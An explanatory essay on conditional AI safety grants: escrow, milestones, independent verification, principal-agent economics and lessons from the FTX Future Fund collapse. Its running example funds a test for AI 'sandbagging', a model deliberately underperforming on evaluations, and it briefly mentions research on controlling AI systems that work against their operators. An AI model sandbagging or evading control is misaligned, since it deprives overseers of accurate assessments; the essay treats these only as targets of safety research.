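# Conditional funding for AI safety: grants held in escrow, paid by milestone and released on independent verification

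## What a conditional grant is, and why AI safety donors are discussing it

A conditional grant is a promise of money that the donor owes only if a stated condition is met. If it isn't met, the donor keeps the money or takes it back. Donors to AI safety, the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, usually send the money once a specialist has read the proposal and assessed the people behind it. In 2026, with far larger sums on the way, some people in the field began to argue that donors should hold back more of the money until there is proof of results.

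Suppose a donor promises $1 million to a four-person research team that wants to build a test for "sandbagging", which is when an AI model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could. The donor pays $400,000 when both sides sign. To receive the other $600,000, the team must publish its test within twelve months, and the test must catch at least 80% of the sandbagging models in a collection the team has never seen. An outside reviewer assembles the collection, runs the test and decides whether the team has met the conditions. If it hasn't, the $600,000 returns to the donor.

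The arrangement has five roles, though one person or body may fill two of them. The donor supplies the money. A grantmaker, usually on the staff of a foundation or advising the donor, picks the team and negotiates the terms. The team is the grantee. The reviewer is the verifier and must be independent of the team, because a team that judged its own work would have $600,000 at stake in the result. Someone must also hold the unpaid money. If the donor holds it, the team must trust the donor to pay. The alternative is escrow, where a third party such as a bank holds the money and must release or return it according to written instructions.

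The same example illustrates a few more terms. The published test that reaches 80% is a milestone, meaning a result or action that is defined in advance with completion criteria and triggers a payment or a decision. The $400,000 and the $600,000 are tranches, or instalments. The gate is the point at which the reviewer's answer decides whether the second tranche is released. A clawback would let the donor recover the first $400,000 after a failure, but it is harder to carry out because the team will have spent the money on salaries. The reviewer can also make mistakes, either approving work the team did not do (a false pass) or rejecting work it did do (a false fail). A false pass might happen because the collection of models leaked and the team tuned its test to it, and a false fail because the reviewer ran the test with the wrong settings.

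### Conditions, restrictions and other ways to pay

Most of the terms donors attach to grants are not conditions in this sense. US accounting rules distinguish conditions from restrictions because the difference determines when a charity may count a gift as income. Under the accounting firm KPMG's (2018) decision tree, a gift is conditional if the recipient must overcome a barrier and the donor has the right to take the money back or drop the promise. A gift with limits on purpose or timing but no barrier is only restricted. The older definition of a condition depended on a "future and uncertain event". According to VSCPA, the Virginia society of accountants, many people misunderstood the difference between a condition and a restriction, and the 2018 revision replaced the uncertain event with the barrier and the right of return.

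If a grant is labelled conditional, neither side records the money until the recipient satisfies the condition, as PwC's *Conditions on contributions* explains. The sandbagging team would therefore show no income from the $600,000 until the reviewer approves the result, and it would be taking a risk if it hired people before then in the expectation of that money. DataArts, which collects financial data from arts organisations, lists as possible barriers an event that has to happen, a measured level of performance, spending on allowable costs, and the hiring of a particular person. The accounting category is therefore wider than the grants AI safety donors are discussing, which add an independent check on the result.

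Here is how the same $1 million would work under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the team gets the money | What the payment depends on | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional grant | $400,000 at signing, $600,000 after the gate | The verifier's answer on a stated milestone | The donor keeps or recovers the $600,000 |
| Restricted grant | $1 million at signing | The donor's choice of project; the team may spend the money on nothing else | The money is gone, and the team has kept its side if it spent it as agreed |
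| Discretionary grant | $1 million at signing, or on fixed dates | The grantmaker's judgement of the team and its plan | The money is gone; the grantmaker may decline to fund the team again |
| Prize | After the result, and only if this team wins | A test open to any competitor | The sponsor pays nothing and the team bears its own costs |
| Loan | $1 million at signing | The lender's view that the team can repay | The team still owes $1 million |

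The rows can overlap. A grant can be both restricted and conditional, and retroactive funding, where a donor pays for finished work at its judged value, is similar to a prize. Staged funding can be confused with conditional funding. If a foundation funds a team for a year, reads the results and then decides whether to fund a second year, each year's grant is discretionary, because good results don't oblige the foundation to continue.

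The first funding for Timaeus, an AI safety research group, is an example of a discretionary grant that went well. In August 2023 four people provided $143,000 through Manifund, a platform that gives individual "regrantors" budgets to spend on their own judgement. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that has since won a $160 million grant. It is hard to think of a milestone, written in 2023, that would have captured what those four people were betting on.

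### The money

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million. Its money comes mostly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and it shared the $400 million figure privately. Its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a somewhat lower total of $351 million for technical research, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Policy grants probably account for the gap between the two 2025 figures.

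Both figures now look small. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than its published total for all of 2025. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by mid-2026.

Then, in November 2026, Anthropic went public. The company, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traces three channels of giving that hang on the share price:

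- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by an estimate from *TechCrunch*, and the company's matching gifts, at up to three shares for one, would add roughly $53 billion.
- The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

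Most of this money is not available yet, because a lock-up bars most shareholders from selling for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to 365. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also told investors that the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. A conditional grant is more binding, because the donor owes the money once the verifier confirms that the conditions are met.

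Nobody knows how much of the new philanthropy from AI wealth will reach AI safety. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company and the new fund is for other kinds of giving, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The one potential use it has singled out for the fund is AI's effect on jobs. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, but that covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, gave a similar figure of around $40 billion in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), assuming the new donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. He had "basically no idea" how much would come through his own organisation.

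The money could also shrink. Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that the older AI safety funders, too, have much of their wealth tied to AI companies. In Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, he asked a few people in the field how likely those companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low.

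### Too few people to judge the grants

The most often cited estimate in this debate is that 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. It comes from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), which Hazell wrote just after leaving Coefficient Giving. He counted full-time equivalents who investigate and recommend grants, and called the result a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including programme leaders and advisers raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. If the narrower count is right, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion alone is $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker in the field. While he worked there, Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

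Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without the hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

That post was a job advertisement, and readers challenged it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five well-known organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. Marcus Abramovitch roughly estimated that there were 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which seemed manageable to him. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low, and that the slow part of the job is finding founders and helping them start new organisations. Muehlhauser added that some well-known groups could use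 more money, but not well enough to meet his organisation's standard for funding. On this evidence, the shortage looks real for new organisations and unknown applicants, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why established groups lack money.

Part of the difficulty is that a grantmaker has to judge both whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant can do it, a distinction Kim (2026) draws in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*. Judging the applicant depends on references and conversations, and Kim notes that evaluations at Coefficient Giving regularly take months. Coefficient Giving has been cutting that time. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Kim proposes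 that specialists design projects in advance, so that the grantmaker only has to judge whether an applicant can carry one out.

All of these remedies depend mainly on a person's judgement. Donors could instead rely more on rules. Judging an unknown team takes roughly the same number of hours each time, so judging twice as many teams takes about twice the work. A rule takes effort to write, but a donor can then apply it to many teams. It also lets the donor check whether a team has succeeded, which is often easier than predicting whether it will. A commenter under Kim's essay made this argument for paying after the fact.

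A conditional grant saves less work than a prize does. In the sandbagging example, somebody still had to pick the team that got the first $400,000, decide that 80% was the right bar, and find a reviewer who understands sandbagging. That reviewer may well be one of the same few dozen people who are already too busy.

### The Manifund essay prize

An essay prize prompted several proposals of this kind in spring 2026. On 20 April, Austin Chen (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, offered $500 for the best answer to the question "What systems might manage the coming torrent of funding?", with entries due by midnight on 24 April. He suggested several problems entrants might tackle, including new donors' feeling that "the vultures are circling". He also linked to Manifold's notes, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, which list complaints that current grants are very slow, restrictive, and based on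 what a project costs instead of what it is worth.

The essays that took up the question proposed different approaches. One proposed large prizes and advance promises to buy safety tools that do not exist yet. Another proposed that big grants grow only as a project passes checkpoints, which amounts to a conditional grant. A third proposed locking AI developers' money behind automatic gates. None of these won, and Chen's choices in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* leaned towards people and culture. Evan Miyazono won first place in the funding category for an essay on "field strategists" who look for problems that no existing institution owns.

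Grantmakers are already familiar with conditional payment. Hazell lists making the second half of a grant depend on milestones among the ordinary ways to reshape a proposal, and 80,000 Hours describes deciding whether to guarantee more money for milestones met as a routine part of the job. How much of the new money should go out this way, and who should check that milestones have been met, are still open questions.

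### Who receives the money

AI safety philanthropy mostly funds nonprofits, academics, small research teams and individuals. Coefficient Giving's recent grants show the upper end of the range. Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, received $160 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators, is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, $68 million over three. Below that level, funding is uneven. Gates (2026), who used to run a grassroots campaign group, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such groups have received very little compared with the rest of the field.

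Today's donors mainly pay for safety work outside the large AI developers. Berger's reason, he told Smith, is that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pay for their own safety research out of revenue and investors' money. There have been exceptions, such as Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit.

A condition gives a donor more influence when the grantee depends on the money. Putting a condition on $600,000 gives a donor strong influence over a team of four, which may have to lay people off if it doesn't receive the grant. The same condition would have no influence on Anthropic, whose share sale raised $81.3 billion, more than sixteen times philanthropists' total spending on AI safety up to the middle of 2026.

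## What donors cannot see: the principal-agent problem in safety funding

AI safety donors can rarely watch a research team at work and understand the research as well as the team does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal pays for work, and the agent who does it knows more about it. A donor who could see and understand everything would have little reason to hold money back, because it would notice poor work early and stop paying. How much a conditional grant helps therefore depends on what the donor cannot see.

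### Hidden action and hidden information

Hidden action means that the donor cannot see how hard or how carefully the team works. For example, the four-person team building a test for sandbagging could train forty models to underperform in different ways and try its test on all of them. Or it could train three, adjust the test until it catches those three, and write a confident paper. The donor receives a paper either way, and a specialist might need weeks to tell the two apart.

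Hidden information means that the donor cannot see how good the team is or how promising its idea is, although the team may know. For example, the team may have run a pilot and found that its method stops working on larger models, or its best engineer may be about to leave for another job.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) sets out the standard model of hidden action. The principal sees a result that depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. A fixed payment gives the agent no financial reason to make the effort. Payment by result does, but it also lowers the agent's pay when luck is bad, a risk people dislike and want compensation for. The best available contract is a compromise between fixed payment and payment by result.

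Holmström quantifies the loss in an example where a repairer's care determines how long a machine runs before it breaks. If the owner could observe the care, the best contract would pay a flat wage in return for full effort. When the owner sees only the running time, the best contract pays more the longer the machine runs, but the repairer still makes only half the effort. Holmström's measure of their joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

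He also proved that any additional information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a verifier. A reviewer who reads the sandbagging team's code and experiment logs will misjudge some of them, but the donor still learns something the paper alone would not reveal. The proof leaves out the reviewer's cost, though, and because qualified reviewers are so scarce, that cost may determine whether a verifier is worth hiring.

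### From donor to grantmaker to grantee

Most large donors never deal with the team directly. Instead, a grantmaker acts as the donor's agent and the team's principal. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures, and rely on Coefficient Giving to find and assess the teams. Grants also need approval inside the grantmaking organisation. Hazell writes that a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on a sub-field but not at all obvious to the chief executive who has to approve it, so part of a grantmaker's job is to argue for it internally. The chief executive has to judge the team mostly from the grantmaker's account.

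The intermediaries between donors and grantees have incentives of their own. Economists have studied this most closely in foreign aid, where principal-agent models are widely used (King, 2026). *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness* (Monkam, 2012) examines how incentives inside aid agencies can create pressure to disburse money, which the paper calls the "Money-Moving Syndrome". Something similar is plausible in AI safety, where Muehlhauser measured the value of a new grantmaker partly by how many millions the hire would move. A grantmaker who recommended a team would also rather not explain why it failed its gate, which is a reason to have somebody else decide whether it passed.

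A team may also answer to several donors at once. Coefficient Giving says many of the top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This can act as an implicit match, where $1 from another funder unlocks about $1 from Good Ventures. Spreading the funding protects a team from one donor's change of mind, but if the grants are conditional, a team that fails another donor's gate could lose both that tranche and the Good Ventures money that would have matched it. Two donors might also set milestones that give the same four people conflicting priorities. An Independent Institute review of a book on aid by Bertin Martens and colleagues describes the same difficulty in aid agencies, where politicians, taxpayers and others all act as principals, and it is unclear who holds the agent accountable and for which objective.

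*What I didn't expect about being a funder* argues that a company that serves its customers badly runs out of money and closes, whereas a nonprofit that achieves little can continue as long as it has a compelling story for donors. Foreign aid has the same problem. The taxpayers who finance it and the people it is meant to help live in different countries, and Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, argues that this separation "blocks the normal performance feedback process". Martens calls this a "broken feedback loop".

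AI safety donors can learn less from beneficiaries than aid donors can. If a village never gets its well, the villagers know, and somebody could go and ask them. The beneficiaries of AI safety work are the people an AI system would otherwise have harmed. They don't know which grant protected them or that they needed protecting, so they can't complain when a grant achieves nothing.

The safety researchers inside Anthropic or Google are outside this chain, because their principal is the company that pays them.

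### How much money a donor has to hold back

Suppose the donor holds back a sum B and pays it only if the verifier passes the work. The team can do honest work at a cost of c, and then passes with probability p. It can also do superficial work that looks similar, at a lower cost of d, and then passes with probability q. The money it received at signing is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. From the gate onwards, the team can expect pB − c if it works honestly and qB − d if it doesn't. A team that cares only about money will therefore work honestly if

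pB − c ≥ qB − d,

which rearranges to

(p − q)B ≥ c − d.

The left-hand side is what the team can expect to lose at the gate by cutting corners, and the right-hand side is what it saves. The difference p − q measures how well the check distinguishes honest work from superficial work. False fails lower p and false passes raise q, so the donor has to hold back more in either case. If the check doesn't distinguish the two at all, p equals q and no amount held back is enough.

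In this example, the grant is $1 million, honest work costs $600,000 and passes 90% of the time, and superficial work costs $200,000. Cutting corners therefore saves $400,000. The table shows the smallest B that removes the temptation to do so, for four values of q.

| Chance that superficial work passes (q) | Sum the donor must hold back (B) | Left to pay at signing | Honest team's shortfall before the gate |
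|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.3 | $667,000 | $333,000 | $267,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| 0.6 | $1,333,000 | Not possible | Not possible |

At q = 0.3 the threat works, but the honest team has to find $267,000 before it gets paid. An established nonprofit could draw on its reserves. A new team of four probably has none, and a lender would notice that even honest work fails one time in ten, in which case the $267,000 is lost. At q = 0.6 the donor would have to hold back more than the whole grant. The $600,000 withheld in the original sandbagging example would fall slightly short even at q = 0.3, because a team that sandbagged would expect to lose $360,000 of it but save $400,000 on the work.

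Better checking narrows the shortfall, but with these costs any error leaves the honest team financing part of the project itself. If p were 1 and q were 0, the donor could hold back $400,000 and pay the full $600,000 cost of honest work at signing. Donors can reduce the shortfall by dividing a project into stages with a gate after each, or by making the grant larger than the work costs, which pays honest teams extra so that dishonest ones have more to lose.

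The condition applies to a team that could do either kind of work. It does much less about hidden information, such as when a group knows it can do only superficial work. On the q = 0.3 terms, that group would collect $333,000 at signing, spend $200,000, and have a 30% chance of another $667,000, for an expected profit of about $333,000. Even if the donor paid nothing until the end, the group would expect $300,000 for $200,000 of work and would still apply. With all payment at the end, it would stay away only if q were below 0.2.

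An honest team with a risky idea might have a 30% chance of passing after $600,000 of real work. Under the same terms, it would expect to lose about $67,000, so it wouldn't apply unless it was willing to subsidise the project. The terms therefore discourage this team but keep the group that was never going to do the work. A grantmaker still has to tell the two apart before anyone signs, and the judgement needed to do that is in short supply.

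### The work that no milestone measures

In the arithmetic above, the $400,000 saved by cutting corners is a gain to the team, but nobody in a nonprofit can take that money home as profit. The staff draw their salaries either way. They mostly gain time, which they might spend on research they find more interesting or on the next grant application. So the problem is often how a team divides its attention, more than laziness.

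Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modelled that choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed wage would be better because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The model shows that the opponents can be right even when the measure is good.

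Their clearest example is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are split between speed and detail, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance. Once any part of the pay depends on finishing on time, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor money, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. If a job done without care is worthless to the owner, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so the problem is separate from the one in Holmström's 1979 paper.

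The sandbagging team's measured task is to catch 80% of the models in the hidden collection. The score leaves out much of what makes such research useful, such as writing up the kinds of sandbagging the team's test misses and following up odd results even when they have nothing to do with the milestone. This work takes time away from raising the score, and with $667,000 depending on the 80%, even an honest team might neglect it.

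The contractor result depends on strong assumptions, the most important being that the two tasks compete for the same hours. Sometimes they help each other instead. For example, building a wide and varied set of sandbagging models would raise the team's score and also teach it a lot about how sandbagging works. When doing one task makes the other easier, the model behind the contractor result implies that the principal should reward the measured task more strongly. A donor therefore mainly needs to know whether the quickest way to reach the milestone involves doing the work the donor wants. It might if the milestone is a well-built test on models the team has never seen, but it almost certainly doesn't if the milestone is "publish three papers".

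Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer should group tasks by how easy they are to measure and give each group to a different person. A donor could do the same by paying one team conditionally to build a tool to a specification and giving another a discretionary grant for exploratory research. Giving one team both grants would work less well, because its members would shift their hours towards the conditional one. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can also limit workers' other activities instead of paying for performance. A restricted grant already does this in part, and a donor could also require key staff to work on the project full time.

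Holmström moved away from bonuses as the main answer. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work began with models "narrowly focused on pay for performance" and later turned to multitasking and the many nonfinancial instruments that firms use.

### Teams that care about the result

People who chose AI safety research probably care about more than money, contrary to the assumption about the team so far. As a grantmaker, Hazell found that the vast majority of the people he dealt with were relatively honest and well-intentioned. There were some grifters, but people trying to fool him were far less of a problem than he had expected.

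The withholding condition can also include motivation. Let m be the dollar value the team places on having done the real work. Honest work is then the better choice if (p − q)B + m ≥ c − d. In the $1 million example at q = 0.3, a team with m = $300,000 needs only $167,000 held back, and a team with m = $400,000 needs nothing held back. Holding back $667,000 from the second team would not make it more honest and would leave it $267,000 short.

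*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) develops a fuller version for schools, nonprofits and public agencies. In its model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the agent's effort is the probability of success. Effort equals the bonus for success plus the agent's own motivation, so one can replace the other unit for unit. When the agent has no good outside offers, the best bonus is half the difference between how much the principal and the agent value success, or zero if the agent values it at least as much. If the principal values success at 0.6, an agent with no motivation gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent with a motivation of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. Across organisations, larger bonuses therefore go with less effort, because principals pay them to less motivated agents.

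Besley and Ghatak cite studies finding that for-profit hospitals in the US used performance bonuses for managers significantly more than nonprofit ones did. This is consistent with their model, but it would also fit others, including Holmström and Milgrom's, if nonprofit hospitals pursue more goals that nobody can measure.

Two features of the model limit its usefulness to an AI safety donor. First, it assumes that the principal can observe perfectly how motivated each agent is, which removes the hidden information. A donor who knew which teams would do honest work unprompted could give them discretionary grants and save the verifier's fee. A new donor facing fifty unfamiliar applicants doesn't know this, and offering them all the same terms puts the burden of guarding against a few grifters on everyone else. Second, when agents could earn more elsewhere, principals in the model offer larger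 bonuses to keep them. AI safety researchers can often get jobs at AI companies, so motivation may not remove the need for financial rewards, although a higher salary might work as well as a bonus.

Conditions might also change how motivated a team is. Economists use the term "crowding out" when payment or monitoring weakens people's wish to do something for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak treat motivation as fixed and leave this possibility to others, among them Richard Titmuss, Bruno Frey, and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. Under the withholding condition, if strict terms halved the motivation of the team with m = $300,000, the donor would have to hold back $417,000 instead of $167,000. None of this shows that milestones have such an effect on AI safety researchers, and a team might even welcome a clear target.

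A related problem does follow directly from their model. If a donor makes money conditional on an organisation changing its mission, the people who joined for the old mission become less motivated and the organisation becomes less productive. The choice of condition therefore matters a good deal. The sandbagging team would probably have chosen an 80% detection rate as a goal anyway. If the donor instead made the money depend on switching to research the team thinks is pointless, the donor might get the milestone but lose the researchers.

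### When the result is barely visible

Every version of the calculation needs a checkable result that depends noticeably on the team's work. In AI governance, which covers policy research, advocacy and regulation, there may be no such result. A malaria programme can count cases, and its staff will probably notice if the bed nets are working. A governance grant might slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps one that is years away. Nobody can tell which grants helped if the catastrophe never happens, and if it does happen, it is too late to use what was learned.

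Discretionary grants have this problem too. A grantmaker who never finds out which recommendations were right has little chance of making better ones. Lewars's *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* cites a finding by the Berlin think tank Future Matters that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

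The problem with a contract on outcomes is that p − q can be small. Suppose a donor promises an advocacy group money if Congress passes a particular bill. The bill has a 20% chance if the group does very little and 25% if it campaigns hard, and the hard campaign costs $400,000 more. With p − q at 0.05, the donor would have to hold back $8 million to make the campaign worthwhile for a group that cared only about money. Even if the group campaigned hard, it would lose the payment three times out of four. Anyone can verify whether a bill passed, but the vote depends too much on things other than the group's work.

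Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that advocacy is hard to link to its results because its impact is often indirect. A later article in the same publication quotes their conclusion that evaluating advocacy is a form of "trained judgment" and not a scientific method. A commenter under *Review of past grants*, a discussion of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote more bluntly about work on the long-term future in general that donors who want the rigour of global health charities should give to those charities.

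Lewars disagrees, at least partly, and writes that "illegibility is a choice". His firm advises major donors and employs a monitoring specialist, so he has a commercial interest in monitoring, but his proposal is inexpensive. The donor and the grantee agree on a few indicators in writing before the money goes out, the grantee gives each a probability, and they score the results once a year. One climate advocacy group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a loan subsidy at the US Department of Energy and a 60% chance of preserving tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power. He accepts that measuring impact is much harder than tracking progress, and that no monitoring plan can settle whether slowing down AI development would be good.

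His indicators would work poorly as conditions for payment. He values them because a grantee can admit that a goal has a 25% chance and then miss it without embarrassment, and he thinks missing an ambitious goal is usually more useful than a perfect record. If $600,000 depended on each goal, the grantee would have a strong incentive to propose goals it was sure to reach. It could also propose things within its control, such as fifty meetings with lawmakers or a set number of reports. Those raise p close to 1, but they also raise q, because a group can hold fifty meetings that achieve nothing.

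Lewars describes a grantee that reported making 20 policy recommendations and admitted, when pressed, that governments had even partially adopted only a fifth of them. The discussion under his post includes a more extreme case. An organisation reported that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite of what it recommended. If the milestone had been a memo to the council, an honest verifier would have had to approve the payment.

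## Escrow: who holds the money and under what rules

Even with a good milestone and an honest verifier, a team won't be paid if the money is gone by the time the verifier approves the work. The donor can keep the unpaid part of the grant in its own account and promise to pay, or put it in escrow.

### How an escrow works

Escrow is most familiar from house sales. The buyer gives the money and the seller gives the deed to a neutral holder, who passes them on once both sides have done what they agreed. *Escrow*, the California Department of Real Estate's guide to the practice in property sales, calls it a "small and short-lived trust arrangement". A donor and a grantee can write most of the same rules into a contract, such as one covering the $600,000 the sandbagging team has yet to earn.

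The donor transfers the money to a bank when the grant begins. Both sides should sign the escrow instructions straight away, because in California a party that has signed alone can still back out. Once both have signed, neither can change the instructions without the other's agreement.

The bank has to be able to follow the instructions without understanding the research. An escrow holder "does not have, and must not exercise, discretionary authority", according to the California Department of Real Estate, so the bank could not act on "pay if the test works well". A workable instruction is to pay when the named reviewer certifies that the test caught at least 80% of the hidden models. The team sends its test to the reviewer, who runs it, and the bank sees only the certificate.

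If the reviewer reports 74% and the team replies that the reviewer used the wrong settings, the bank can't settle the argument. In California it could ask a court to decide who gets the money, a procedure called interpleader. But a judge would probably know nothing about sandbagging, and the team would have salaries to pay in the meantime. It would be cheaper to name a second reviewer at the start and agree that that reviewer's answer is final.

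A California escrow holder cannot accept performance after the deadline unless both sides extend it. If the certificate had to arrive within the twelve months, the team could lose $600,000 because the reviewer fell ill. It would be safer to give the team twelve months to submit its test and the reviewer another two months to answer.

If the team fails, the money goes back to the donor. The escrow instructions should make this return automatic. If it needed both sides' agreement, as it may when a house sale runs out of time, a team that has just lost $600,000 might refuse. The instructions should also specify who gets the interest, and who gets the money if the donor no longer exists. Returning the money to the donor means the donor gains if the reviewer wrongly fails the team, which is a problem if the donor also chose the reviewer. The two sides could instead name another charity to receive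 it.

### Four ways to make the money conditional

Escrow is only one way to make the $600,000 depend on the result.

| Arrangement | Who has the $600,000 before the gate | Protection for the donor | Protection for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge with no contract | The donor | It can drop the promise at any time | Only the donor's wish to keep its reputation |
| Tranches from the donor's own account | The donor | It pays nothing for failed work | A legal claim if the donor changes its mind, but perhaps a worthless one if the donor is bankrupt |
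| Escrow | A third party | It gets the money back after a failure | The donor cannot withdraw the money or spend it on something else |
| Payment in advance with clawback | The team | A legal claim after a failure, but perhaps a worthless one if the team has spent the money | It can pay for the work as it goes, but a false fail leaves it in debt |

Of the four arrangements, only clawback removes an honest team's cash shortfall before the milestone is verified. The threat of having to repay would work better on a large company, which has assets to recover, than on a team of four people with no reserves. Escrow leaves the shortfall in place, although a lender might be more willing to cover it, because almost the only remaining risk would be that the team misses the milestone.

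Escrow mainly protects the team, but it also solves a problem for the donor. Once the sandbagging test is public, the donor can use it whether or not it pays. The team knows this, and knows that the donor might run out of money, so it will discount the promise. Let r be the chance, in the team's view, that the donor won't pay after a pass. The condition for honest work then becomes

(1 − r)(p − q)B ≥ c − d.

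In the earlier example, where superficial work passed 30% of the time, the donor had to hold back $667,000 of the $1 million. If r is 10%, the donor has to hold back $741,000, and the honest team's shortfall rises from $267,000 to $341,000. If r is still 10% but superficial work passes half the time, the donor would have to hold back $1.11 million, which is more than the whole grant. Escrow brings r close to zero, so the donor can pay more at signing and still credibly threaten to withhold the rest.

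A 10% risk is plausible for donors whose wealth is in AI shares, given the odds of a crash that Austin Chen reported. The escrow would have to hold cash, because escrowed Anthropic shares would fall along with the rest of the donor's wealth. Public money can be unreliable too, as uncertain annual budgets in the US fusion programme showed. Escrow provides certainty, but the donor gives up the use of the money, and probably some investment return, for as long as the project lasts.

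### The FTX Future Fund

A major funder of AI safety ran out of money in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which supported work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022, aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), which summarised a Reuters report. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff announced the same day that they had resigned and that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Some university researchers never got the money it had promised, while others tried to repay their grants without waiting to be ordered to.

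*Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), by the managing counsel of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes how the bankruptcy could affect grantees. Those with a binding agreement for money they had not received might count as unsecured creditors, but it was unclear whether anything would be left for them. Those who had received money faced two possible claims. A "preference" claim covers payments in the 90 days before bankruptcy, and she expected the estate to ask for at least some of that money back. According to one commenter's notes from a call with lawyers, the lawyers thought such claims "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. A "fraudulent conveyance" claim covers payments in the two years before bankruptcy and can be brought against a grantee who did nothing wrong.

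The two-year rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lets a bankruptcy trustee undo a payment that the debtor made to defraud creditors, or made while insolvent without getting reasonably equivalent value. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave the debtor something of value. Research does little for the donor's creditors, even though it may be worth a great deal to the world. An exception for charitable gifts covers only gifts from individuals, not companies, and does not apply if the donor intended fraud.

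The court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024) reported that the estate's lawyers contacted over 300 nonprofits about these claims. Together the nonprofits had received more than $200 million, and the lawyers collected about $70 million from over 50 of them without going to court. The lawyers decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism projects, announced in *EV updates* that it had paid back $26,786,503, equal to everything it received from FTX in 2022.

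Other cases went to court. In May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). That November it filed over thirty more suits within a few days, several of them against nonprofits and political committees, according to cryptocurrency newsletter writer Molly White. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims against grantees passed the same month, though grantees who had agreed to extend it could still be sued. A grantee in New Zealand commented there that other countries may allow longer.

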